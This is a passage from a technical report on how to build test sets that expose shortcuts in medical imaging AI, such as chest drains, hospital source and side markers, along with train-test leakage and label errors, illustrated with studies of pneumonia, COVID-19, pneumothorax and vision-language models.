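When the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the internal score was higher and the gap between it and the external score was wider. The Indiana figures are uncertain because that collection contained only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest Indiana figure (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819).

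The small number of cases also matters for the networks trained at a single hospital. The NIH network dropped from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.717 at the NIH. On the Indiana images, they scored 0.725 and 0.756, and neither drop was statistically significant. An auditor with only the Indiana images might have concluded that both networks generalised well.

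A model can learn to recognize where an image was taken even when the product is restricted to one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department for all 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so the department was somewhat predictive of it.

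### COVID-19 models and shortcuts that travel

The early COVID-19 models are the best-known case of a shortcut built in by the way researchers assembled the data. Many teams took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up and then tested the resulting networks on a second dataset:

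- Dataset I took its COVID-19 images from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images were the 112,120 X-rays of the NIH collection, from a single American hospital.
- Dataset II was meant to be a fairer comparison, with both kinds of image from the region of Valencia in Spain. It combined 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals with 96,270 older X-rays from one hospital.

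DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half of their advantage over chance. Networks trained on Dataset II dropped even further, from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on Dataset I, although their training images came from a single region. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

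The team then edited images to find out what the networks relied on. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing which side is left or right, and its style differed between the collections. Swapping the markers of one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's logit from −13.86 to −0.01, moving its score from almost 0 to about 0.5. The positive image's logit fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. External testing catches shortcuts like marker style because another hospital will use different markers.

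In both datasets, patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned with their shoulders closer to the top edge. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised its logit by about 6.5, so the network responded to shoulder position. A network that learned this cue from Dataset I would still benefit from it on Dataset II, which may account for part of its external AUC of 0.76.

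DeGrave and colleagues looked for other shortcuts that could also work on external images. They trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and every AUC was at least 0.949 on both internal and external images. From this they concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the COVID-19 networks' performance. Those networks' drop in performance on external images supports part of that conclusion, but showing that other networks can learn to recognise sex and beam direction does not show that the COVID-19 networks relied on either.

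To help a network at both places, a shortcut must also be associated with the same diagnosis at each. The study's counts suggest that beam direction was not. In Dataset II, the beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the COVID-19 images and 4.7% of the others. In Dataset I, the figures were 26% for images from the COVID-19 collection and 40% for the others. Dataset I would therefore have misled a network that had learned in Spain to associate a frontal beam with COVID-19, which may be one reason for the larger drop from Dataset II to Dataset I.

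DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external testing alone is not enough. Zech and colleagues recommended it, ideally with images from a varied collection of hospitals, but also warned that shortcuts arising from common medical practice, such as those involving chest drains and portable scanners, may generalise well. An external hospital is therefore more useful to an auditor if its practices differ from those at the training hospitals. A nearby emergency department, where few patients have been treated yet, may be a better test of a pneumothorax model than a ward on another continent that resembles the training hospitals.

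### How easily models recognise the source

Cropping out the side markers may not stop networks from recognising a hospital, because other parts of the image can also identify it. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which collection an image came from, using four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They sampled 100,000 images from each and saved them all in the same format and size. No patient appeared in both the training and test images. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

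| What the network received | Score of the best network |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Lungs, heart and main artery only | 99.0% |
| Shapes of the organs, without any X-ray texture | 86.6% |
| Outlines of the organs | 88.6% |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of each collection's images that the network identified with how often it was right when it named that collection.

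Some of this may reflect real differences between patients, since age, sex and body build affect the shape of the chest. The segmentation program that produced the organ shapes may also trace organs differently in images from different scanners. In any case, a disease model gains from recognising the source only if disease is more common in some sources than in others.

Each source in a test set, as in a training set, should supply both diseased and healthy images. If an auditor takes diseased images from one hospital and healthy ones from another, every difference between the hospitals is correlated with the diagnosis. This is true even if the set is external, with neither hospital having supplied training data. If the model responds to one of those differences, its score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to disease.

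### Overlap with the training data

Public datasets often include images from other public datasets. A 2021 review of 62 papers on COVID-19 imaging models found serious flaws in all of them, including the use of "Frankenstein" datasets, which are assembled from other datasets and renamed, according to AuntMinnie's *Frankenstein datasets, other flaws hamper COVID-19 AI studies*. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on many of the images it was trained on.

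Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, measured the overlap between training and test images in public collections of brain MRI scans. To find resized or re-saved copies, they shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels, removed differences in overall brightness and contrast, and calculated the correlation between each test image and every training image. They counted pairs with a correlation of 0.98 or more as duplicates. A collection of children's chest X-rays served as a control.

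| Collection | Test images | Identical file in training set | Near-identical image in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickparvar (brain) | 1,600 | 0 | 460 (28.8%) |
| SARTAJ (brain) | 394 | 88 (22.3%) | 259 (65.7%) |
| Chest X-rays (control) | 624 | 0 | 0 |

The results of a duplicate search depend heavily on the method. A search for identical files would have found no duplicates in the Nickparvar collection, while a common type of image fingerprint flagged 93% of the control images because chest X-rays all look alike. The brain collections also overlap. Nickparvar contains 82.9% of SARTAJ, so a model trained on Nickparvar and "externally" tested on SARTAJ is mostly tested on images it was trained on.

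The training and test sets also shared patients. Part of the Nickparvar collection comes from an older release with 3,064 slices from 233 patients. The team could trace 201 test images to that release, and for 192 of them (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network on Nickparvar. When they removed the 460 duplicates from the test set, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) rose slightly, by 0.009, although duplicates would be expected to inflate scores. The best network scored 0.950 both times. They offer three possible reasons: the duplicates may have been harder than the other images, the training may have been too short for the networks to memorise them, or the task may have been so easy that memorising didn't help. Other slices from the same patients remained in the test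 set, so the experiment can't rule out that the networks benefited from recognising patients.

There is good evidence that the task was easy because the scans with tumours and those without came from different sources. A simple program that received only file properties, such as size, dimensions and compression settings, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The best network, which received the scans themselves, reached 0.989, and ResNet-50, a widely used design, reached 0.967. The networks never received the file properties, so they can't have used them directly. But sources that differ in file format probably also differ in sharpness and framing, which a network can detect from the pixels.

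A baseline like this takes minutes and needs no access to the model under audit, so it is worth running on any candidate audit set, but it needs separate test images. In the chest X-ray control, the same program scored 0.992 when the team trained and tested it within the training images, but 0.496, no better than guessing, on the official test set.

The auditor of a deployed product usually can't check whether test images also appear in the training data, because the training images are secret. The safest test images are therefore unpublished ones, preferably taken after the product's release.

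### Labels that the image does not support

Even a fully independent test set can give wrong results if it is mislabeled. Programs that extract labels from radiologists' reports can only find what the reports mention. Radiologists write these reports to answer the treating doctor's question, and may leave out a finding that is already known, such as an enlarged heart.

In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in half of them. The collection's own labels marked 14 of those 1,080 studies (1.3%) as positive. In 55 of the 1,066 missed cases, the label reflected an explicit denial in the report. In nearly all the others, the report didn't mention heart size, and 979 of them were labeled "no finding".

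These labels would make a good model look poor. A model that agreed with the re-reading radiologists on every image would flag 1,066 of the 2,144 studies that the collection labels negative, giving it a specificity of about 50%. An auditor who trusted the labels might look for a shortcut to explain those apparent false positives, even though the model was correct.

The 1.3% figure doesn't describe the whole collection, because the researchers chose equal numbers of positive and negative studies and included only patients who were well enough for a standard standing X-ray and had not been in intensive care. Reports may mention an enlarged heart more often when it matters to the treatment. The radiologists also had the written reports and any side views, so their labels are not based only on the frontal image that a model would receive. Agreement also varied by finding. Agudelo-Londoño and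 colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and obtained 0.011 for an enlarged heart, 0.120 for partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and 0.319 for fluid around the lungs.

Label errors distort an audit most when their frequency depends on the concept the model is suspected of relying on. If radiologists mention a small pneumothorax less often once a drain is in place, a model that correctly detects it will seem to produce more false alarms on images with drains, which would look like reliance on the drain. Before comparing the model's performance on images with and without the concept, the auditor should have radiologists re-read a sample from each group and compare the label error rates. The radiologists should see the same images the model receives, but not its output.

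### Sequestered collections

A published test set loses its value as developers learn from it, even if they never train on its images. They may pick the design that scores best on it, or start from a network that someone else has already tuned to it. Homeyer and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a test set only once, on the finished product. Ideally, they add, the images should stay unpublished and an independent body should run the evaluation.

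When a collection is sequestered, the organization that holds the images keeps them on its own computers, runs each submitted model there and returns only the results. The developer can't train on the images or look through the model's mistakes for hints.

Limiting the number of attempts still matters, because scores leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUC of 0.90, and the test set is small enough that each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.92 on average, with the increase due entirely to repeated testing. The inflation would usually be smaller than this, because versions of the same model tend to make similar errors.

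Sequestering also works only if the images are new to the developer, and a hospital that donates scans to the collection may already have sold them to a company. To guard against this, the developer and the collection's managers could compare fingerprints of their files, which Homeyer and colleagues suggest as a way to identify a dataset without revealing its contents. Judging by the brain scans, though, fingerprints of exact files would miss any image that someone had resaved in another format.

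Outsiders can't inspect the images in a sequestered test set for side markers, drains or doubtful labels, which makes auditing harder. If the holder returns only an overall AUC, the set is no better at exposing shortcuts than a public one. The holder can fix much of this by labelling the features suspected of acting as shortcuts and reporting results separately for each combination of feature and diagnosis.

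### What regulators ask for and developers report

Homeyer and colleagues compared rules on test data for AI in pathology in 2022 and found them more detailed in the United States than in Europe. When the FDA authorised its first AI pathology product in 2021, it set requirements for later products of the same type. Test sets must be "representative of the entire spectrum of challenging cases" and cover several operators, scanners and clinical sites. Developers must break down performance by relevant subsets, such as patient groups and scanner types, and disclose known gaps in the data in the product's labelling.

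The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests had no specific requirements for test sets. A draft of the AI Act, which the EU has since adopted in amended form, called for test data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Hardly any collection with human labels would meet that standard literally. Homeyer and colleagues found that none of these rules specified how developers should meet the requirements or how anyone should check that they had.

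Developers' test sets have been narrower than the rules suggest. Many FDA-authorised AI devices were tested at only a few sites with limited geographic spread. Pathology studies typically used thousands of slides from hundreds of patients, but fewer than five sites and fewer than five types of scanner. With so few sites, a large number of slides gives little protection against shortcuts. If one of four hospitals is a cancer centre with its own scanner, that scanner will be correlated with cancer in the test set however many slides each hospital sends.

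A developer could let readers check for this by publishing the number of diseased and healthy images from each site and scanner. Those counts are enough to calculate the AUC of a model that predicts disease only from where each image was taken, as Zech and colleagues did for pneumonia. If that AUC is close to the product's own, the test set offers little evidence that the product has learned to recognize the disease.

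## Which concepts and patient groups the set must contain

Unless the auditor alters the images, an audit can reveal a model's reliance on a concept, such as a drain or a ruler, only if the concept varies within the set and someone has labelled it. For example, counting the images from each scanner can expose a link between scanner and diagnosis only if someone recorded the scanner.

The invented pneumothorax model had a logit of 2d + 3c − 2.5, where *d* stands for a collapsed lung and *c* for a drain. If no image in the set shows a drain, the logit is always 2d − 2.5, and a model that had never learned about drains could give the same outputs. If every image shows one, the logit is always 2d + 0.5, which also depends only on the lung. If only some images show a drain and nobody has labelled which, healthy lungs score either 0.08 or 0.62, and the auditor can see that something besides the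 lung is changing the scores but not what it is. Unexplained variation like this is a warning that a concept is missing from the list.

### One model, two explanations

Even when a set contains and labels a concept, the result depends on the other images in the set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) were, to their knowledge, the first to study this dependence, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used a ResNet18, a small standard network, which recognised 365 kinds of scene in everyday photographs. They explained the network once with each of two datasets labelled for objects and their parts, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

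They compared three kinds of explanation. The first was a regression that predicts the network's output from the concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. The second, NetDissect, names each neuron after the concept that activates it most strongly. The third was the concept activation vector (CAV).

| Scene or neuron | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
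|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Neuron 9 | plant | potted plant |
| Neuron 239 | pool table | horse |

NetDissect gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. For the CAVs, the team chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images and measured the cosine similarity between the two versions of each vector. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average was 0.078. For comparison, two random directions in the 512-dimensional space of a ResNet18's last representation usually have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero.

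Yet the vectors had an average AUC above 0.85 on their own collections. Many directions can separate the same images, so a good AUC doesn't show that an auditor has found the one direction in which the model encodes a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

They tested each method on only one network, so the size of the effect in medical models is unknown, but the same problem could easily arise there. If an auditor fits a drain vector to X-rays from intensive care, where many patients also have breathing tubes and heart monitors, the vector may partly represent those devices.

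### Concepts that are harder to learn than the diagnosis

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognise a bed. To check such assumptions, the same researchers trained a linear classifier for each concept on the representations of a network pretrained on ImageNet. They scored concepts and scenes by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and colours, and 65.9% for the species.

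A standard method explained bathroom scenes, which scored 43.3%, using concepts that were harder to learn: toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%). For all ten scenes the team examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. The team recommends using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class being explained.

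The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene scores came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers on top of a general network. A low concept score may mean that there were too few labelled examples or that the concept was too small in the images. Even so, if an auditor can't train a classifier to find a concept, a claim that the model relies on that concept needs other evidence, such as tests with edited images.

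Restricting an audit to easy concepts would probably exclude more disease signs than shortcuts, since a drain is much easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung. The audit might then attribute a pneumothorax model's predictions almost entirely to drains and wires because its list of concepts omitted the signs of the disease itself.

There is also a limit to how many concepts people can reliably check. In one study, 125 online participants found 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. The participants were not experts and the images showed everyday scenes, but a radiologist with a checklist of 100 items per X-ray is likely to miss things too.

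### Whether the set should resemble the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing images distributed similarly to the training data. This seems to conflict with an auditor's need for many images of collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with drains.

An audit set with the same proportions as the training data would contain the same shortcut. At the drain rates in the data of Rueckel and colleagues, a set of 500 collapsed and 500 healthy lungs has 375 collapsed lungs with drains and 435 healthy lungs without. Someone who ignored the drains and answered "drain" for every collapsed lung and "no drain" for every healthy one would be right for 810 of the 1,000 images. A drain vector fitted to this set may well partly represent collapsed lungs.

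The advice makes more sense for the appearance of the images than for the mix of combinations. The auditor can match scanners, patient positions, ages and image processing to those in images the model has likely been given, so that its representations behave normally, and still include equal numbers of each combination of drain and collapse. Images of combinations that are rare in practice may also be unusual in other ways. For example, a healthy lung with a drain often belongs to a patient recovering from a collapse or an operation.

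### Hidden subgroups

Disease labels are coarse. "Lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a label contains unrecognised subsets that affect how well a model works. They expected models to do worse on subsets that are rare, hard to see, badly labelled or lacking a shortcut that the other cases have.

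Their hip-fracture data supported the first two. The model missed subtle fractures more often. It also detected only 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the total, compared with 98.1% of all fractures. MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal, illustrates the effect of bad labels. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints were the most common subgroup, but MURA's labels marked only 60% of them as abnormal, so the model had learned from labels that were often wrong. It's unclear how much of the low AUC comes from the labels and how much from the subtle appearance of worn joints.

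The three ways of finding subgroups fail in different circumstances. An expert who lists subgroups in advance can start from an existing taxonomy. For example, *In the Picture*, a review of medical imaging datasets by Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), divides possible shortcuts into those that come from the patient (age, sex, race, body build, breast density) and those that come from the surroundings. The surroundings include visible objects, such as drains and pen marks, and scanner effects that people may not be able to see. Any such list goes out of date as new treatments and diseases appear.

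Reviewing errors needs no list, but it works only if the shortcut causes errors in the set. On a ward where nearly all patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) have drains, a model that detects drains instead makes few errors for a radiologist to review. The radiologist who noticed the drain problem had enough errors to review because 20% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had no drain. When the model flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

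The clustering method used the model's last representation of each image to group the images of one class into two, then three, four and five clusters. From each grouping, it took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, it kept the one that lay furthest apart. A person still had to look at the clusters and recognise what the images in each had in common. The method also needs the model's representations.

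*Domino* avoids that requirement by taking its representations from a separate model trained on images paired with text. *Domino* (2022) describes an algorithm with three steps:

1. Embed every image with the separate model, which places images and phrases in the same space, so that an X-ray with a drain should lie near the words "chest drain".
2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the images as a blend of several overlapping groups. It takes account of each image's label and the audited model's prediction as well as its position in the space. Two groups of similar-looking images can therefore separate if the model is right about one and wrong about the other.
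3. Describe each group by finding phrases that lie close to it.

This method requires only the audited model's outputs, so it works on a closed product. However, it can find only groups that the separate model can tell apart, and suitable models don't exist for every kind of scan. *Domino* also lists groups with a weak signal as a problem for future work.

Outlier detection methods, like clustering, can miss failures caused by small differences in how a scanner records an image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that these methods catch grossly unusual images but have difficulty detecting subtle changes. To find these failures, the auditor needs the scanner settings or a measurement of sharpness and noise taken from the pixels.

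### When the missing group is a whole diagnosis

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image and can be asked about many diseases, so an auditor must choose which diagnoses to include. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, built an audit set from the NIH chest X-rays. They combined two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (present or absent) into 84 cells and drew 72 images for each, 6,048 in all. Every sex and age group therefore had the same mix of findings. They left out pneumonia because the collection had only five positive images of men over 80, and they merged the two oldest age bands.

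For each image, the models answered a yes-or-no question about one finding. Qwen2.5-VL is a general-purpose model, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are medical versions of it, and MedGemma is a medical model with a different base. A fifth model answered "no" almost every time. The table gives the percentage of 432 positive images in which each model detected the finding, and the last row gives its accuracy on the whole set.

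| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Infiltration | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy, all images | 69.8 | 62.0 | 53.4 | 51.8 |

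The average didn't really hide the striking zeros, since 53% and 52% are barely better than chance. MedGemma is a better example of a misleading average, because it had the highest accuracy yet missed most pneumothoraces and wrongly reported partly collapsed tissue in 68% of the images without it.

The wording of the question did not cause the pneumothorax failures. Qwen detected none with any of four prompts. When the researchers forced HuatuoGPT to answer in one word, it detected 79% of nodules but only 6% of pneumothoraces, and its false alarms for nodules rose about as much as its detections of them. Both models also detected none of 432 pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR, a collection where radiologists outlined the air in each image.

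The researchers found no differences by sex or age after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, their grid had no cells for drains, which made a later part of the study hard to interpret. They trained linear probes to test whether the models encoded pneumothorax even when they answered that it was absent. When the positive images were limited to 92 without a visible drain, the probe's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 for Lingshu and from 0.545 to 0.421 for Qwen. The probes had apparently been detecting drains to some extent, but subtracting a drain direction from the representations changed the AUC by at most 0.067.

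Kale and Bajwa treat the AUCs on SIIM-ACR, 0.851 for Lingshu and 0.716 for Qwen, as the decisive result. The outlines rule out lungs that had already re-expanded. But a lung can contain both air and a drain, and the collection has no drain labels, so a probe that detects drains could also score well. Settling the question would require labeling the drains in SIIM-ACR.

### Where concept labels come from

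The easiest labels to get are those that already come with the images. Chest X-ray collections usually include age and sex, but few include race. Among American brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020, 77% reported sex, 10% race and 4% ethnicity, according to the review by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. None of the public fetal ultrasound collections they discuss has demographic data. Many collections don't record whether "sex" means sex or gender. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures that matter to patients don't always correspond to the attributes developers already have. A hospital's archive may record the scanner model for every image but nothing about drains.

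People can label almost anything visible, but labeling costs money. Annotators' outlines of a healthy liver vary little, but their outlines of small lung nodules vary a lot. Even a word such as "opacity" can mean different things in different countries. The usual precaution is to have several people label a small, varied sample first and measure their agreement. Some concepts can be labeled without a doctor. Studies have found that laypeople can spot surgical instruments in videos of operations, so trained non-experts could perhaps label rulers and side markers, leaving radiologists to label signs of disease.

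Image-text models can label thousands of images for hundreds of concepts. The best-known medical example is MONET, which researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford built for skin images. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 105,550 pairs of images and descriptions from PubMed and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. Training places each image close to its own description in a shared space. To label a new photograph for "ulcer", a program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and the word in that space. The University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) presents it as a tool for checking datasets as well as models.

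According to a copy of the model card on AlphaNeural's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* page, MONET's labels are competitive with those of models trained on dermatologists' annotations. That comparison is an average over concepts, but an auditor needs to know the accuracy for the concept in question. The similarity score also has no natural cut-off between "present" and "absent", so someone must set one using images with reliable labels.

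Label errors distort an audit most when the concept is rare. Suppose a program marks 90% of the images that have drains and 10% of those that don't. Among 1,000 images of healthy lungs, 130 of them with drains, it marks 117 correctly and 87 wrongly. A model that flags every image with a drain and no others would produce false alarms on 100% of the images with drains, but the auditor would measure only 57% in the marked group. If only 20 of the images had drains, the auditor would measure 16% and might mistake serious reliance on drains for a modest weakness.

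The drain labels in the vision-language study may have had this problem. Two of the audited models generated them, and labelled 54.0% and 52.7% of 150 pneumothorax images as showing a drain. The radiologist who labelled the test set for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of pneumothoraces from the same NIH collection. The samples differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the models may have missed many drains. If so, some of the 92 "drain-free" images contained drains.

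### Searching for concepts nobody listed

With automatic labels, an auditor can test a whole dictionary instead of a short list. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, did this with the 20,000 most common English words plus a list of dermatology terms. Visual concept ranking (VCR) works as follows:

1. An image-text model scores every image for every word by cosine similarity.
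2. For each word, a linear regression learns to predict those scores from the audited model's representations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector *v*.
3. For each image, software computes the gradient *g(x)* of the output, here the log-probability of the answer "malignant". The concept's importance is the average of g(x)·v over all images. Unlike a TCAV score, this average reflects the size of the response as well as its direction.
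4. The program repeats everything on resampled versions of the image set and keeps the concepts whose average importance differs from zero. With 20,000 words, the threshold is a p-value of 0.05 / 20,000, or 0.0000025.

The threshold is less strict than it looks because resampling the same images more often lowers the p-value without adding evidence. The ranking is therefore more informative than the significance.

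When the researchers used a model to tell normal chest X-rays in CheXpert from abnormal ones, "wiring" was one of the top concepts. The images that scored highest for it showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Few auditors would have listed "wiring", but it is a plausible shortcut because doctors attach these devices to patients they already believe to be ill. The ranking makes it a good candidate, and auditors could test whether the model relies on it by adding or erasing wires in the images.

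Concept names can be misleading. For skin images, the top concepts included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin), but the highest-scoring photographs showed the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy. Similarly, "hair" turned out to mean scalps. Janizek and colleagues confirmed the ink finding by drawing purple dots on artificial pictures of skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" on dark skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on light skin only when it didn't. A set with ink marks only on light skin could therefore have missed the shortcut if the prompt included examples.

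The team also fine-tuned models on drawings of simple shapes, where they could measure the true effect of each feature. VCR scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features but failed for the two that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom). It might therefore miss a cue like the shoulder position that influenced the COVID-19 networks. In a harder test, a feature counted against the label in training but accompanied it in the audit images. VCR got the direction of its effect right in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated concept scores with outputs. Unlike VCR, the simpler method doesn't need gradients, so it works on closed products.

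Sometimes the auditor suspects that a model uses an attribute, such as sex, but doesn't know which signs of it in the images the model relies on. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) offer a way to narrow this down. One of their test cases was a network that detects fluid around the lungs, trained on CheXpert images in which 90% of the positive cases were women and 90% of the negative cases were men. On a balanced test set, its accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis, depending on the network design.

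The researchers trained two more networks on balanced data, one to detect fluid and one to predict sex. For every test image, they made heat maps of the regions that influenced each of the three networks. They divided the maps into a grid and ranked the cells. They then used a linear formula to predict the ranks of the audited network and the sex network from those of the balanced fluid network, and subtracted the predictions from the actual ranks. If the remainders are correlated, the audited network emphasises the same places as the sex network, beyond what detecting fluid would explain. A program then sorted images with similar patterns into eight groups, because a single average map could hide a cue that appears in only some images.

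In the chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns concentrated around the breast shadow and the area below the lungs, while the evidence for fluid lay in the lungs. This gives the auditor a more specific concept to label than "sex". The groups also differed in their error rates, so an auditor can start with those that had the highest.

The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, heat maps from inside the model and enough data to train two networks, so most outside audits cannot use it. It also works poorly for cues spread over the whole image. In pathology slides, where the attribute was the hospital, the maps were mostly diffuse, and covering the supposed shortcut regions widened the performance gap between groups.

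Achara and colleagues formed the groups on one half of the test images and used the other half to estimate how well the groups predicted errors. Auditors should take the same precaution with any concept found by a search. Out of 20,000 words, a few will fit the model's behaviour on a particular set of images by luck. New images, labelled for the concept by people who haven't seen the model's output, are needed to identify them.

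## How correlations in a test set hide shortcuts

Once someone has labelled the chest drains in a test set, an auditor can calculate how often they appear in images of collapsed lungs and in images of healthy ones. Those two percentages largely determine whether the set can reveal that a model relies on drains.

### The chest-drain calculation

Take again the drain detector, which flags every X-ray with a drain and no others. Its sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs with drains, p₁, and its false-positive rate is the share of healthy lungs with drains, p₀. The average of its sensitivity and specificity gives the AUC:

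AUC = (p₁ + 1 − p₀) / 2

At a hospital where 80% of collapsed lungs and 5% of healthy lungs have drains, a model that labels a lung as collapsed whenever it has a drain would have a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.875. It would score higher than a model that responds only to signs of collapse and has an AUC of 0.85.

The table shows both models' results on four test sets. It also includes the invented model with a logit of 2d + 3c − 2.5, which recognises every collapse but adds 3 to the logit whenever it detects a drain.

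| Test set | Collapsed lungs with drains | Healthy lungs with drains | Drain detector | Mixed model | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 80% | 5% | 0.875 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Second hospital | 70% | 4% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Reversed | 5% | 80% | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

At the second hospital, the drain detector's AUC falls by less than 0.05, which a reader could easily attribute to different scanners or patients. In a balanced set, drains are equally common among collapsed and healthy lungs, so they carry no information about the diagnosis and the drain detector has an AUC of 0.50, whether 10% or 90% of each group has drains. In a reversed set, where drains are more common among healthy lungs, the detector ranks most pairs of healthy and collapsed lungs in the wrong order. An AUC far below 0.50 suggests that something is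 causing a model to score healthy images above diseased ones.

The mixed model is the more realistic worry, and it has the best score of the three at both hospitals. An auditor might try to detect its reliance on drains by calculating separate AUCs for images with and without them. Both would be 1, because a drain adds the same amount to the logit of a collapsed lung and a healthy one. The model misranks a pair only when the collapsed lung has no drain (logit −0.5) and the healthy lung has one (logit 0.5). Such pairs make up 1% of all pairs at the first hospital, 25% in the balanced set and 76% in the reversed set, and the model's AUC falls short of 1 by these amounts.

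The honest model's constant 0.85 rests on the assumption that collapses are equally easy to see with and without a drain. This assumption needs to be checked in real data.

### Pneumothorax with and without drains

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues varied the share of images showing chest drains in real test sets. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and drew three random samples of each size. Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled drains in CheXpert until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. A radiologist labelled the drains in NIH-CXR14.

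Each test set contained 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the average AUC of the networks trained on 24,000 images and the AUC a pure drain detector would have on the same sets.

| Pneumothorax images in the set | Drain detector (calculated) | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with drains | 1.00 | 0.847 | 0.811 |
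| 150 with, 150 without | 0.75 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| 300 without drains | 0.50 | 0.767 | 0.655 |

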